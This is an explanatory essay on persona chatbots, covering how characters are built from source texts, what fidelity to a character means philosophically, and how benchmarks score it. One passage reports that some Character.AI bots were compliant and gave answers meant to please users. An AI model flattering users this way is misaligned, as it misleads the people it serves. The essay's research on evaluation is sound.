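# Persona chatbots: whether a character can be fixed in advance from reference material, and what fidelity to it means

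## What persona chatbots are and what "pre-programmed" could mean

A persona chatbot is a program that converses as a particular character, such as Sherlock Holmes, Cleopatra, a living celebrity, someone's late grandfather, or a person the maker invented. Nearly all now run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The maker usually starts from reference material about the character, called the source text, which might be a novel, a biography, a set of interviews or an archive of messages. The maker hopes the chatbot will respond as the character in the source text would. Fidelity is how well the chatbot's behaviour matches what the source text supports.

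Amateurs make many of these chatbots. Character.AI, a platform where users write and share characters, had 18 million chatbots and more than 20 million active users, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 2,468 descriptions written by chatbot creators and about 2,000 Reddit posts. Many users wanted romantic role-play or a story to take part in, although they are usually said to want companionship. The form for making a character requires only a name and a greeting, so some characters are based on very little text.

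Companies and researchers have other reasons for giving chatbots personas. Replika offers each user a single companion to customise. The pizza chain Domino's gave its ordering assistant a name, Dom, and a friendly manner. *Building Better AI Agents* (Sun, Zhan and Such, 2024) uses Dom to show how a persona can represent a brand, and also describes simulated students on whom trainee teachers can practise. *PersonaEval* (2026) notes that personas increasingly stand in for human survey respondents in social research. Other developers try to replicate one real individual, which *TwinVoice* (2025) and others call building a digital twin.

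These uses need different kinds of persona. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) separates demographic, character and individualized personas, and shows all three in a chatbot that teaches philosophy as Socrates. The chatbot plays an ancient Greek philosopher, plays Socrates in particular, and adapts over time to one pupil. Fidelity mostly concerns the character persona, because it requires a particular someone to be faithful to. Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish persona from personality. If the maker asks for Sherlock Holmes, that specifies much more than bravery and cleverness, and a chatbot given only those two traits may resemble Holmes at one moment and Hermione Granger at the next.

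### How one model can play many parts

A language model does one small thing over and over. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, which in words is

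P(next token | all the text so far).

A maker therefore has two main places to put a character: the text to the right of the bar and the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that turn that text into probabilities.

Most makers set the persona through the text the model reads. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, a limit called the context window. Before the user types anything, the maker fills part of the window with a system prompt, a set of instructions about how to behave. It can be very short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its *Prompting best practices* that even one sentence assigning a role makes a difference. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a developer casting the model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. People who build fictional characters tend to write more, often as a character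 card, a structured description of the character's traits, speech, relationships and knowledge, frequently with sample dialogue. They may also add retrieval, in which software searches the stored source text for passages relevant to the user's latest message and adds them to the window. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), another survey, calls prompting the predominant approach to role-play and attributes its appeal to simplicity and effectiveness, since it needs no further training.

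It works because the training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, and predicting the next line of dialogue well requires some grasp of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example: a model needs something like a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. Suppose a user types "I've lost my keys." If the context window holds only that message, a typical chatbot offers a list of places to look. If a description of Holmes comes first, the likeliest reply is different, perhaps a remark about the fresh mud on the user's left cuff. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the text before the message differs.

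The second place is the weights. After pretraining, the first round of training on general text, a developer can change the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. A maker can use it to teach a model one character, but the big developers have already used it for their own character, the helpful default assistant that answers when nobody has assigned another persona. According to the persona selection model, an account by Marks and colleagues, this assistant is one of many characters that a language model learns to simulate in pretraining, and later training selects and refines it. Its makers do not have complete control over it. Anthropic writes in its *Assistant Axis* that even the people shaping the assistant don't fully know who it is, because its personality depends on countless associations in the training data. So someone who writes a Holmes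 card for a commercial model is adding it to a model that already has a different character.

### Written in advance, determined in advance

The early character chatbots were clearly pre-programmed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that played a psychotherapist by finding keywords in the user's sentence and applying a rule attached to them. One rule turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, presented PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. They gave it the life story of a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker. They also gave it numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust that changed in response to the interviewer's remarks, and a stock of mostly prewritten replies.

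"Pre-programmed" can mean that someone wrote the character down in advance, or that what they wrote determined in advance how it would respond to any given input. Both are true of programs like these. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) offers a test of the second. It describes restoring the original code and running it with Weizenbaum's published script, after correcting some typos. Nearly sixty years on, the program followed the published conversation except in two places.

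The maker of a Holmes chatbot writes a character card, and a language model generates the replies. How far the card determines those replies is an open question. Kieserman and colleagues treat the descriptions they collected as evidence of how creators want a chatbot to behave, and make no claim from them about how it does behave.

One reason for the gap is chance, because the software draws each token from a range of possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. This variation doesn't necessarily mean the character has changed, since an actor can play Hamlet differently on two nights and still be playing Hamlet.

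Gaps in the description matter more. Sun and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose maker described it as a 21-year-old physics student from Canada with a particular temperament. It likes bowling in one conversation and prefers skiing in the next. Both versions fit the description, but they are different people, and the maker may never notice because nobody can list every trait in advance or think to ask about each one.

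Shanahan and colleagues make a related point with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the model can give consistent answers without having picked one. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. They think a character works the same way. The model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, which makes it more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. They concede that the problem is easy to fix in the game by having the model record its object in notes the user can't see. A card may do something similar for a character, because later replies can stay consistent with the facts it puts in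 the context window, while facts missing from the window may come out differently each time.

The user also writes part of the text. Every message and reply accumulates in the context window, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains, and some chat applications drop the oldest material first when the window fills up. A 500-word character card is most of what the model has to work from at the first message, but only a small fraction after an hour. Shanahan and colleagues expect the conversation to extend or overwrite the original characterisation, so a user can lead the chatbot into quite a different role without meaning to.

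None of this shows that a character can't be determined in advance, but it affects what that can reasonably mean. A useful standard is that the material in place before the conversation is enough to keep the replies within the range the character would give, whatever the user types. Requiring every word to be fixed would be too strict, because Holmes himself, if he existed, could answer a question in many ways and still be Holmes. In places, makers can come closer to fixing the words. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* advises them to list common scenarios in the prompt with the expected responses, which is a little like putting a piece of ELIZA's script inside a language model. Such a list directly covers only the situations the maker foresaw, so the model has to generalise from the description for everything else.

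### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a source text can fix a character in advance, in this looser sense, needs four premises.

1. The source settles how the character would respond.
2. What it settles can be given to a model, including what the character does not know and how it changes.
3. A model so equipped acts on it.
4. It goes on doing so as the conversation lengthens.

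If all four hold, the character is fixed before the user sends a message. An invented conversation shows how each could fail. Suppose a maker builds Holmes as he is in *A Study in Scarlet*, Arthur Conan Doyle's first novel about him, when he has just moved in with Dr Watson. The system prompt contains a careful character card and the relevant chapters.

The user begins by asking what Holmes's mother was like, and the chatbot describes a severe woman who taught him chess. The reply isn't exactly wrong, but nothing in the source text makes it right, because Conan Doyle never describes her. Another run might produce a cheerful woman who hated games. Premise 1 fails here. A defender could say the novel at least settles that Holmes would brush the question aside. Perhaps he would, but that is a reader's inference from his general manner, and another reader might think he'd answer it.

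Next the user asks how Holmes survived the Reichenbach Falls. The chatbot gives a gripping account of his struggle with Professor Moriarty, which takes place about ten years after the novel. Here the source is enough to show that the answer is wrong, because the Holmes of *A Study in Scarlet* has no such memory and ought to be puzzled. Premise 2 fails because the model was trained on the later stories, and the card's list of what Holmes knows did not remove that knowledge. The maker could add a line about Reichenbach, but would then have to think of every other later event a user might bring up.

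The user moves on to Dupin, the detective in Edgar Allan Poe's stories. In the novel Holmes dismisses Dupin as inferior, but the chatbot replies with the default assistant's tact, saying that he and Dupin each have their strengths. The passage is clear and was in the context window, so premise 3 is the one that fails.

Suppose instead that the chatbot, playing Holmes, is correctly scathing about Dupin. It and the user then spend two hours discussing the user's bad week at work. When Dupin comes up again, Holmes calls him an inspiration. The question and the card are the same as before, and nothing in between gave Holmes a reason to change his opinion. This is persona drift, and it counts against premise 4.

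A user may see all of these as the same fault, Holmes being slightly out of character, and may not see the invented mother as a fault at all, but they need different remedies. Conan Doyle never wrote a mother for Holmes, so engineering can't recover one. A better card might well fix the Reichenbach problem, while correcting the praise for Dupin may require a different model or further training of the same one. The premises can also hold to different degrees for different characters. Someone who left twenty years of letters gives a maker far more material than a butler who speaks twice in one chapter.

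They also depend on each other in testing. To test whether a model acts on its source text, a tester must first decide what the right response would have been, which means taking a position on premise 1. That is easy with Dupin, but with the mother, two careful testers could mark the same reply differently, so the model's score would depend partly on who marked it.

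## What fidelity to a character means and how it is tested

Conan Doyle wrote four novels and 56 short stories about Sherlock Holmes, but a user can easily ask a question that none of them answers, such as what Holmes thinks of smartphones. A chatbot playing Holmes will still reply, and it isn't obvious that its reply can be right or wrong.

### When an unwritten reply can be wrong

Philosophers studied this problem long before chatbots, as a question about what is true in a story. The usual starting point is David Lewis's 1978 paper *Truth in Fiction*, which uses Sherlock Holmes as its main example. Conan Doyle never states that Holmes has two nostrils, but a reader who gave him three would be mistaken. Lewis explains this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. He considers the worlds where someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact, and among these, the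 ones that otherwise differ least from ours. People in those worlds have two nostrils, so Holmes does too. Inspector Lestrade's blood type varies across those worlds, so Lewis concludes that there is no answer to what it is.

Lewis also offered a second version, which measures closeness to what the author's community commonly believed instead of to the facts. The two versions can lead to different conclusions about "The Speckled Band", where Holmes works out that the murderer sent a viper down a bell-rope. Lewis discusses an objection that this kind of viper can't climb ropes. Holmes may therefore have got the case wrong on the first version, but he solved it on the second, because Conan Doyle's readers had no trouble believing in the snake. The second version seems better for a chatbot, since hardly anyone who asks Holmes about the case wants him to retract his solution because the snake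 couldn't have climbed the rope.

Lewis was explaining what happens in a story, but his method can be extended to a chatbot, which has to produce what Holmes would say in a conversation that no story contains. Suppose someone hands Holmes a smartphone in each of the close worlds. He would almost certainly examine it closely, since in *The Sign of the Four* he infers a man's sad history from the scratches on a watch. In none of the worlds does he unlock it and order a cab. He finds it delightful in some worlds and vulgar in others. The source text therefore requires some features of a reply, excludes others and leaves the rest open, such as whether his mother taught him chess. A reply is faithful if it has everything the text requires and nothing the text excludes.

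Later philosophers doubted that Lewis had found the right rule for sorting these cases. Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), dropped Lewis's possible worlds and asked what an informed reader would reasonably take the story's teller to believe. This works better for Dr Watson's war wound, which is in his shoulder in the first novel and his leg in the second. Lewis had to amend his account to handle contradictions, but on Currie's account the teller can have inconsistent beliefs. Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), argued that no single principle covers every work and that some questions about fiction are silly, such as how Othello, a plain soldier, comes to speak such fine verse. A chatbot has to answer such questions if a user asks them, though a reader could ignore them.

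A more practical objection is that readers disagree about characters. In *Social Chatbots and Character*, Bell (2026) studied how members of a Reddit forum judge the chatbots on Character.AI. When a chatbot played an existing character, users compared it with their own mental version from a book or show. Bell calls this a transmimetic response and notes that these versions overlap but differ from person to person. Bell also chatted with a bot of Pip from *South Park*, a version of Pip from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The bot called Estella "a sweet girl", which she isn't in either source. Bell reads the line as a sign of how naive this Pip is, but another tester could mark it as a mistake.

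Authors also change their minds about their characters. In *A Study in Scarlet* Watson lists Holmes's knowledge of astronomy as nil, but in "The Greek Interpreter" he and Holmes chat about changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis. Adaptations add material too. Many people would expect Holmes to say "Elementary, my dear Watson", a line Conan Doyle never wrote.

Specifying which writing a chatbot should follow, such as *A Study in Scarlet* alone, deals with revisions and adaptations of the character. Testers can then judge fidelity against that writing. This matters because a Holmes who discusses the Earth's axis is faithful to one story but not to another. A user who grew up with a television Holmes may still find the faithful chatbot wrong. Specifying the text also doesn't resolve disagreement between its readers, but a tester can ask several of them and count as unfaithful only the responses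 that nearly all would rule out.

So the first premise, that the source settles how the character would respond, is true only in a weak form. The source rules out many responses but rarely requires a specific one. That fits the standard of keeping replies within a range, but the range widens as questions move further from the story, and a very wide range is easy to stay within.

### Six ways to match a character

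A chatbot can match or miss a character in at least six respects. The examples below use the Holmes of *A Study in Scarlet*.

| Kind of fidelity | In the novel | A chatbot fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Holmes shares rooms in Baker Street with Watson | says he lives alone in Oxford Street |
| Ignorance | He doesn't know that the Earth goes round the Sun | explains the solar system |
| Speech style | He is precise, formal and a little theatrical | says "no worries" |
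| Traits | He is vain about his detective work | plays down his talent |
| Choices | He takes a case although he expects the police to get the credit | refuses until they promise to name him |
| Stage of life | He has only just met Watson | reminisces about their many cases |

One reply can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a user asks this Holmes about Copernicus, and the chatbot says: "My dear fellow, Copernicus did for the heavens what I do for crime. He threw out the comfortable theory and kept the observations." The style is good and the vanity is perfect. But the Holmes of this novel has never heard of the theory, and when Watson explains it he promises to do his best to forget it. A grader reading for voice would give the reply high marks, and a grader with the book open would fail it. The opposite is just as easy to produce. "Sorry, I'm not familiar with him! Could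 you tell me more?" gets the ignorance right and everything else wrong. (Ignorance and stage of life need specially built tests, because the question has to tempt the model into using what it knows.)

Fidelity is also different from consistency and believability, which often accompany it. A Holmes who is modest in every reply is consistent but unfaithful to the source. A character is believable if it seems like a possible person, which a user can judge without a source text. One user quoted by Bell, for example, complained of evil characters who develop a conscience as soon as the user mentions being sad, and asked who behaves like that in real life. *From Persona to Personalization* similarly distinguishes a model's general ability to role-play, which includes fluency and engagement, from how well it reproduces a specific character.

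User satisfaction can conflict with fidelity. Kieserman and colleagues found that many Character.AI users want romance, and a Holmes who falls in love with the user may please them because he is unlike the Holmes in the books.

### Interviewing the character

Researchers have put most of their ingenuity into measuring traits. The obvious method is to hand the chatbot a personality questionnaire and ask it to rate itself from 1 to 5 on each statement. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *INCHARACTER*, argue that this works badly. Filling in a form conflicts with staying in character, so some chatbots refuse, and the ratings may contradict how the chatbot otherwise behaves. (Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, examine whether such ratings are valid for chatbots at all.)

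Wang and colleagues replaced the form with an interview. They turned statements such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" into questions for the character to answer in its own words, and asked each one in a fresh conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next. A second language model then scored each trait from the answers, with the character's name removed so that it couldn't rely on the character's reputation. They compared the scores with the character's reputation among fans, taken mainly from a website where people vote on characters' personalities. A trait counted as present if more than 60% of voters saw it and absent if fewer than 40% did. They dropped the traits in between. This is a sensible way to handle reader disagreement, but it also removes the hardest cases.

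The test covered 32 famous characters, including several from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and 14 questionnaires. Most of the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so the results don't describe current chatbots. On the 16 Personalities questionnaire, the best interview set-up matched the fans on 80.7% of individual traits. Guessing would get about 50%, because each trait has only two possible values. The same set-up matched the fans on every scored trait for just 44.8% of the characters. If errors were independent, four traits at 80.7% each would all be right about 42% of the time, so the second figure follows largely from the first. This suggests the errors were spread across many characters. On the Big Five, the questionnaire that academic psychologists generally prefer, the same set-up got 76.6% of traits and 31.2% of whole characters right.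 Self-rating got at most 67.1% and 10.4%.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much readers disagree. They recruited 93 annotators who knew the characters, two or three for each, to fill in all 14 questionnaires on the characters' behalf. The annotators' average agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even people who know a character disagree about it, so a chatbot that disagrees with one of them may well agree with another.

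In interviews, chatbots from Character.AI matched the fans on about 52% of traits on both main questionnaires, hardly better than a coin toss. GPT-3.5, given only a written description, matched them on 71% and 79%. The Character.AI bots sounded human, but they tended to be compliant and give answers that would please the user.

A perfect score on this test would still be weak evidence of fidelity. Many clever, cold, untidy people would get the same scores as Holmes, and a chatbot could get every trait right without knowing who Watson is. The test also gives each character a single fixed label, which Wang and colleagues admit suits James Bond poorly because he has changed a lot over the years. An interview records how a character describes itself, which may differ from what it chooses when something is at stake.

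### Scoring one sentence at a time

A chatbot's average score can match its persona even when none of its sentences do. Suppose a persona is neither extroverted nor introverted, and the chatbot writes four sentences about its day. In two it gushes about parties, and in the other two it longs for solitude. A grader who rates each sentence from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted) gives two 5s and two 1s. The average is 3, which is the right score for this persona.

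Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, built their test around this problem. They split a reply into sentences, had GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait, and threw out sentences with no sign of personality in them. Then they calculated three scores. The first is accuracy:

accuracy = sentences in the target band ÷ all rated sentences.

The target band for a middling persona runs from 2.33 to 3.67, so the four sentences above score 0. The second is internal consistency:

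internal consistency = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ratings) ÷ (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating).

The four ratings have a standard deviation of 2 on a scale that spans 4 points, so this is also 0. The third score, retest consistency, compares the spread of ratings from two rounds of answers to the same prompt. It depends on how far one set of ratings would have to move along the scale to match the other.

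Researchers tested 15 one-line personas, a high, middling and low version of each Big Five trait, on 12 models. Each model answered interview questions, wrote essays and wrote social media posts, 30 times per task and persona. For GPT-4o, accuracy was 0.73 in interviews, 0.58 in essays and 0.52 in posts. Accuracy for the disagreeable persona fell from 0.81 in interviews to 0.47 in posts. Interview questions practically name the trait, which prompts the model to display it. Scores from interviews like those in *INCHARACTER* therefore probably overstate how well a chatbot stays in character in ordinary conversation.

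The kind of persona affected scores even more. GPT-4o scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when playing personas high in a trait, such as "agreeable" or "emotionally stable", and between 0.19 and 0.40 when playing personas with a middling level of a trait. Shin and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has pushed the models towards socially desirable traits.

Accuracy scored sentence by sentence usually agreed with accuracy scored once for the whole reply (correlation 0.91). Scoring each sentence is useful mainly when the two disagree, and for the internal consistency score, which correlated only weakly with the older measures (about 0.4).

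Some exceptions may not be faults. In Shin and colleagues' example, GPT-4o plays someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted and writes about enjoying coffee with friends, finding it draining and then wanting to be alone. The essay scores 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for consistency, but it fairly describes many people who would call themselves neither. To score well, it would have to show a mildly sociable person in every sentence. Watson describes Holmes as tireless when a case interests him and barely able to speak or leave the sofa for days when none does, so a faithful Holmes could score badly. The measure suits personas simple enough to show in each sentence. For a character from a novel, someone would first have to work out which changes in behaviour the source text supports before counting any of them as errors.

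### Scoring a whole conversation

Some faults only appear over many replies. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSess*, give the example of a chatbot that ends every message to a distressed user with a question. Each message looks attentive, but together they read like a form letter. Their test, published in May 2026, scores the conversation as a whole:

1. A language model invents a user who might plausibly talk to the character.
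2. A model plays that user and talks to the chatbot for ten turns.
3. A model judge reads the whole conversation alongside the character's profile and looks for listed faults and merits.
4. Each fault or merit has a weight, and the score is the baseline plus all the weights that apply, kept between 1 and 5.

The judge does this separately for four qualities: interactive ability, human-likeness, contextual coherence and role consistency. Only role consistency is mainly about fidelity. The faults listed under it include sliding into a generic AI voice, contradicting the character's core values and giving up a position under provocation. The overall score is the plain average of the four, so a lively and coherent chatbot can earn most of its marks without being much like its character.

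To check the judge, three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models, each playing eight characters, and scored them on the same four qualities. Zhang and colleagues then compared the models in pairs and counted how often the judge and the annotators ranked the same one higher, which would happen half the time by chance. The judge agreed with the annotators 83% of the time on interactive ability, 77% on human-likeness, 73% on coherence and 67% on role consistency, the quality closest to fidelity. When the judge marked replies one at a time instead of reading the whole conversation, agreement on interactive ability fell to 20%, which means it mostly ranked the models in the opposite order to the annotators.

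Two features of the design may also make the test too easy. The simulated user is instructed to be lazy and passive and to reply in about 10 to 20 words, so it seldom supplies the provocation that the judge is supposed to watch for. Real users push much harder. The judge also works from a profile of the character and never consults the book. If the profile omits Holmes's ignorance of astronomy, the chatbot could lecture on Copernicus without getting a lower score.

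### How far to trust the scores

All three tests rely on a model judge, and these judges have a mixed record. They do well on narrow questions. Shin and colleagues showed people 250 pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair showed more of a trait. The participants' rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait. In the interview study, GPT-4's trait scores had 89% agreement with human ratings of the same answers, with near misses counted as half.

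Broader judgments go worse. *PersonaEval* tested whether models can identify which character is speaking, which seems the least a judge should be able to do. Most fell well short of people. Three of the 2025 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always had the right character among their top two guesses, and newer ones may do better still. But recognising a character is easier than judging how well somebody plays it. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had models play 100 characters and collected scores for role consistency from both the judge and human annotators:

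| Model | Judge's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.88 | 3.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | 3.38 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 4.83 | 3.36 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-character | 4.50 | 3.47 |
| Coser | 3.34 | 3.09 |

Human raters gave the models similar scores, but put Doubao, a model built for playing characters, slightly ahead of the three general-purpose models that the judge ranked above it. A maker who chose a model by the judge's score could easily pick the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to judges favouring writing that resembles their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge was a Gemini model and it inflated Claude's overall average by more (1.11 points) than Gemini-3-pro's (0.95). It seems to overrate polished general-purpose models as a group. Repeating the test doesn't correct the error, since the judge's scores barely moved over nine trials per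 model.

If a model was trained on famous books such as the Holmes stories, a good performance may owe little to the material the maker supplied, and the same method could fail with an obscure character or a private person. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) tested this by replacing the character's name with a placeholder before the model replied and restoring it before grading. On a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, GPT-4o's score for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5, a statistically significant drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 3.25 to 3.23, which was not significant, and Llama 3.1 stayed at 2.91.

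Those effects are small, but they don't show that memorised fame matters little, because Peng and Chen removed only the name of the character being played. In their own example, Harry Potter becomes an anonymous character whose friends include Ron and Hermione, so a model can still easily identify him. The experiment shows that names help some models a little, but not how well they would play someone they had never read about. Testing that requires characters from unpublished or very recent writing.

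Another remedy is to score the parts of fidelity separately. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model bases its behaviour on the supplied persona, picks out what matters at the moment, stays within what the character could know, and expresses this in natural speech. One of its eight measures compares replies with and without the character's name. With an ordinary prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 7.95 out of 10. In English, it scored 8.67 for keeping its replies similar with and without the name but only 6.63 for handling questions outside the character's knowledge, a weakness that the average alone would not reveal.

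Even separate scores are averages over many replies, so they can hide a serious break in character. If Holmes is superb for 49 replies and then says that as an AI he has no opinions, he scores 98%, but the user will remember the fiftieth reply. When every reply has an independent 2% chance of such a break, about 64% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). For a maker who wants to know whether a character will hold, the share of conversations with no serious break is more useful than the average, but none of these three tests reports it.

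## How a source text is turned into instructions for a chatbot

A novel may settle how its hero would respond to a question, but the second premise is that this information reaches the model. The simplest way to supply it would be to paste the whole book into the prompt. The 126 novels behind *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) average about 134,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of many current models. But the relevant lines would be a tiny part of the prompt, and the character would know how his own story ends. Most makers condense the book first. This takes several steps, and at each one details about the character can be lost or a model can make something up.

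### From book to scenes

The maker first chooses which version of the character to use. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, described an early system that imitated 32 characters, mostly from television, novels and games. For Li Yunlong, a Chinese army commander, they used the television series rather than the novel because it has more dialogue. They also split one martial-arts hero into two characters, Qiao Feng before he discovers his origins and Xiao Feng after. A maker could likewise split Holmes into one character who knows no astronomy and another who chats about the Earth's axis.

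Software then cuts the book into pieces small enough for a model to process. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 771 well-known books. They cut at chapter headings, then merged short pieces and split long ones. When a cut fell in the middle of a scene, they had a model flag the unfinished scene and carried it over into the next piece.

The pieces may also be in the wrong order, because novels don't always tell events chronologically. Halfway through, *A Study in Scarlet* jumps back several decades to Utah. *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) used a model to work out when each scene takes place in the story, and moved a scene only if a separate check found enough evidence in the text.

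### From scenes to a profile

Next, a model reads each piece and extracts information about the characters. For *CoSER*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the plot, recorded what each character went through and copied out the conversations, noting the setting and what each speaker wanted. It then matched the different names for each person, so that Lord Snow and Jon Snow became one character. Finally, it wrote a profile of each character, covering background, personality, motives, relationships and how the character changes. This produced 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations.

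The spoken lines in these conversations come from the books, but the model was allowed to infer actions and thoughts from the context. An inferred thought looks as authoritative as the real line beside it. The problem is worse in books whose narrator doesn't know what the character is thinking. Watson narrates most of the Holmes stories, for example, so a model would have to make up nearly all of Holmes's private thoughts.

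Profiles leave things out too. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* notes that a word limit on the whole profile makes some parts less detailed. *OSPD* (2026), which reuses the CoSER characters, reports a manual check of 200 summaries, 94% of which accurately preserved the character's most salient traits. That is a good rate, but the most salient traits are also the easiest to preserve.

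Many characters barely have enough material for a profile. The same researchers started with 17,966 characters from famous books and kept only 8,932, about half, after removing those with thin documentation or too little dialogue. Makers can fill the gap with invented material. Language models wrote 31,974 of the 54,726 dialogues in the ChatHaruhi dataset.

### A card for Tom Sawyer

The fence scene in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* (1876) is a good worked example. Tom has to whitewash his Aunt Polly's fence on a Saturday. Ben Rogers comes past eating an apple and makes fun of him, but Tom ignores him and keeps painting. When Ben asks if he really likes the work, Tom replies, "Does a boy get a chance to whitewash a fence every day?" Ben is soon begging for a turn, but Tom refuses until Ben offers him the whole apple. He then gives up the brush "with reluctance in his face, but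 alacrity in his heart". Other boys follow, and Johnny Miller trades "a dead rat and a string to swing it with" for a turn.

A maker might get these card entries from it:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Lives with Aunt Polly; knows Ben Rogers | Stated in the book |
| Speech | Rural and informal; answers a question with a question | Tom's lines |
| Traits | Cunning; hates chores | Inferred from what he does |
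| Habit | Gets help by acting as if a chore were a privilege | Inferred from the whole scene |
| Memory | Got other boys to paint the fence and pay him for it | Summary of the events |

The second trait depends on the narrator. Someone who had only Tom's spoken lines would conclude that he enjoys painting fences. Li and colleagues preferred extracts from novels to contain as little text outside the dialogue as possible, which would make this kind of mistake more likely.

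A published card for Tom shows how subtle the losses can be. It comes from *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (by a separate team of Wang and colleagues), the study whose eight measures the previous section described. GPT-4.1 drafted the study's profiles, and people then checked them against the novels to remove invented details. The card lists Tom as mischievous, clever, adventurous and resourceful. In the fence scene, it describes him boasting to passing boys with "energetic showmanship". Tom does boast a little in the scene, but the trick works because he ignores Ben and seems unwilling to share. A chatbot that followed this card might sound like a salesman. The card also says the boys pay in "small treasures", which leaves out the dead rat. Nothing in the entry is flatly false, which may be why the checkers didn't correct it.

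For each reply, the software puts the card together with everything else the model needs. With the entries above, the prompt might read:

> Play Tom Sawyer, a boy who lives with his Aunt Polly in a small Missouri town. You are cunning and hate chores. When you want help, you never ask for it. You act as if the job were a privilege and wait for people to beg. You once got other boys to paint a fence for you and pay for the chance.
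>
> An example of how you talk: "Does a boy get a chance to whitewash a fence every day?"
>
> (Any passages the software has retrieved from the book go here, followed by the recent conversation and the user's new message.)

Suppose a user asks Tom how to get a lazy brother to weed the garden. Twain never wrote this conversation, but the card contains enough for a good answer. Tom would recommend weeding with great care and refusing to let the brother near the garden. Next the user asks what Johnny Miller gave Tom for his turn whitewashing the fence. The card doesn't include that detail, and a model relying on it might generate a wrong answer, such as a marble. The software would have to retrieve the right passage, unless the model had learned in training that the answer is a rat.

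### Description, dialogue and retrieved passages

The three kinds of material in this prompt are useful for different things.

| Material | Conveys well | Conveys badly |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Facts, relationships, what the character tends to do in new situations | Voice, small details |
| Example dialogue | Vocabulary, rhythm, length of replies | Motives, behaviour in other moods |
| Retrieved passages | Particular events, exact wording | Anything the search misses, the character as a whole |

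ChatHaruhi relied mainly on retrieved scenes. Its software converted every scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It did the same with the user's message and picked the scenes that matched best. Li and colleagues wrote the result as a conditional probability, which in words is

P(reply | system prompt, retrieved scenes, conversation so far, new message).

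The scenes could take up 1,500 tokens and the conversation 1,200, enough for six to ten exchanges.

Li and colleagues considered speech habits the easiest part of a character to imitate. But models trained as assistants tend to avoid repeating text from the prompt, so they had to instruct the model to reuse the character's original lines. The model's own style still came through, and adding a description of the character's personality at the end of the instructions helped. They based this account of what worked for them on comparing replies for three characters, and published no scores.

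Wang Duoyu, the hero of a film comedy, has to spend a fortune in a month without telling anyone why, but a chatbot playing him kept giving the secret away. A script can include the secret without making it clear enough that the character would never tell a stranger.

Searching by similarity also has a blind spot. The question about weeding resembles the fence scene because both involve getting someone else to do a chore, but a search might return a scene about gardens. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* tries to deal with this by labelling each scene with the kind of situation it shows and the phrases that should bring it to mind. (A maker can also restrict the search to what the character knows at that point in the story.)

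*CoSER* tested which kinds of text are worth retrieving. Summaries of a character's experiences and past conversations consistently improved performance, while raw passages from the book barely helped, possibly because most sentences in a novel aren't there to show what one character is like. But a summary of Tom's experiences might well omit the rat, so a chatbot that has to answer detailed questions probably needs the raw text as well.

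In another of their tests, models had to play out a scene from a novel, either from the beginning or after reading the scene's first three lines. With those lines, the gap between the scores of a large and a small version of Qwen-2, an open model, shrank from 11.5 to 8.8 points out of 100. The lines serve as example dialogue by showing how the characters talk, which helps a weaker model more. They also reveal where the scene is going, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with voice.

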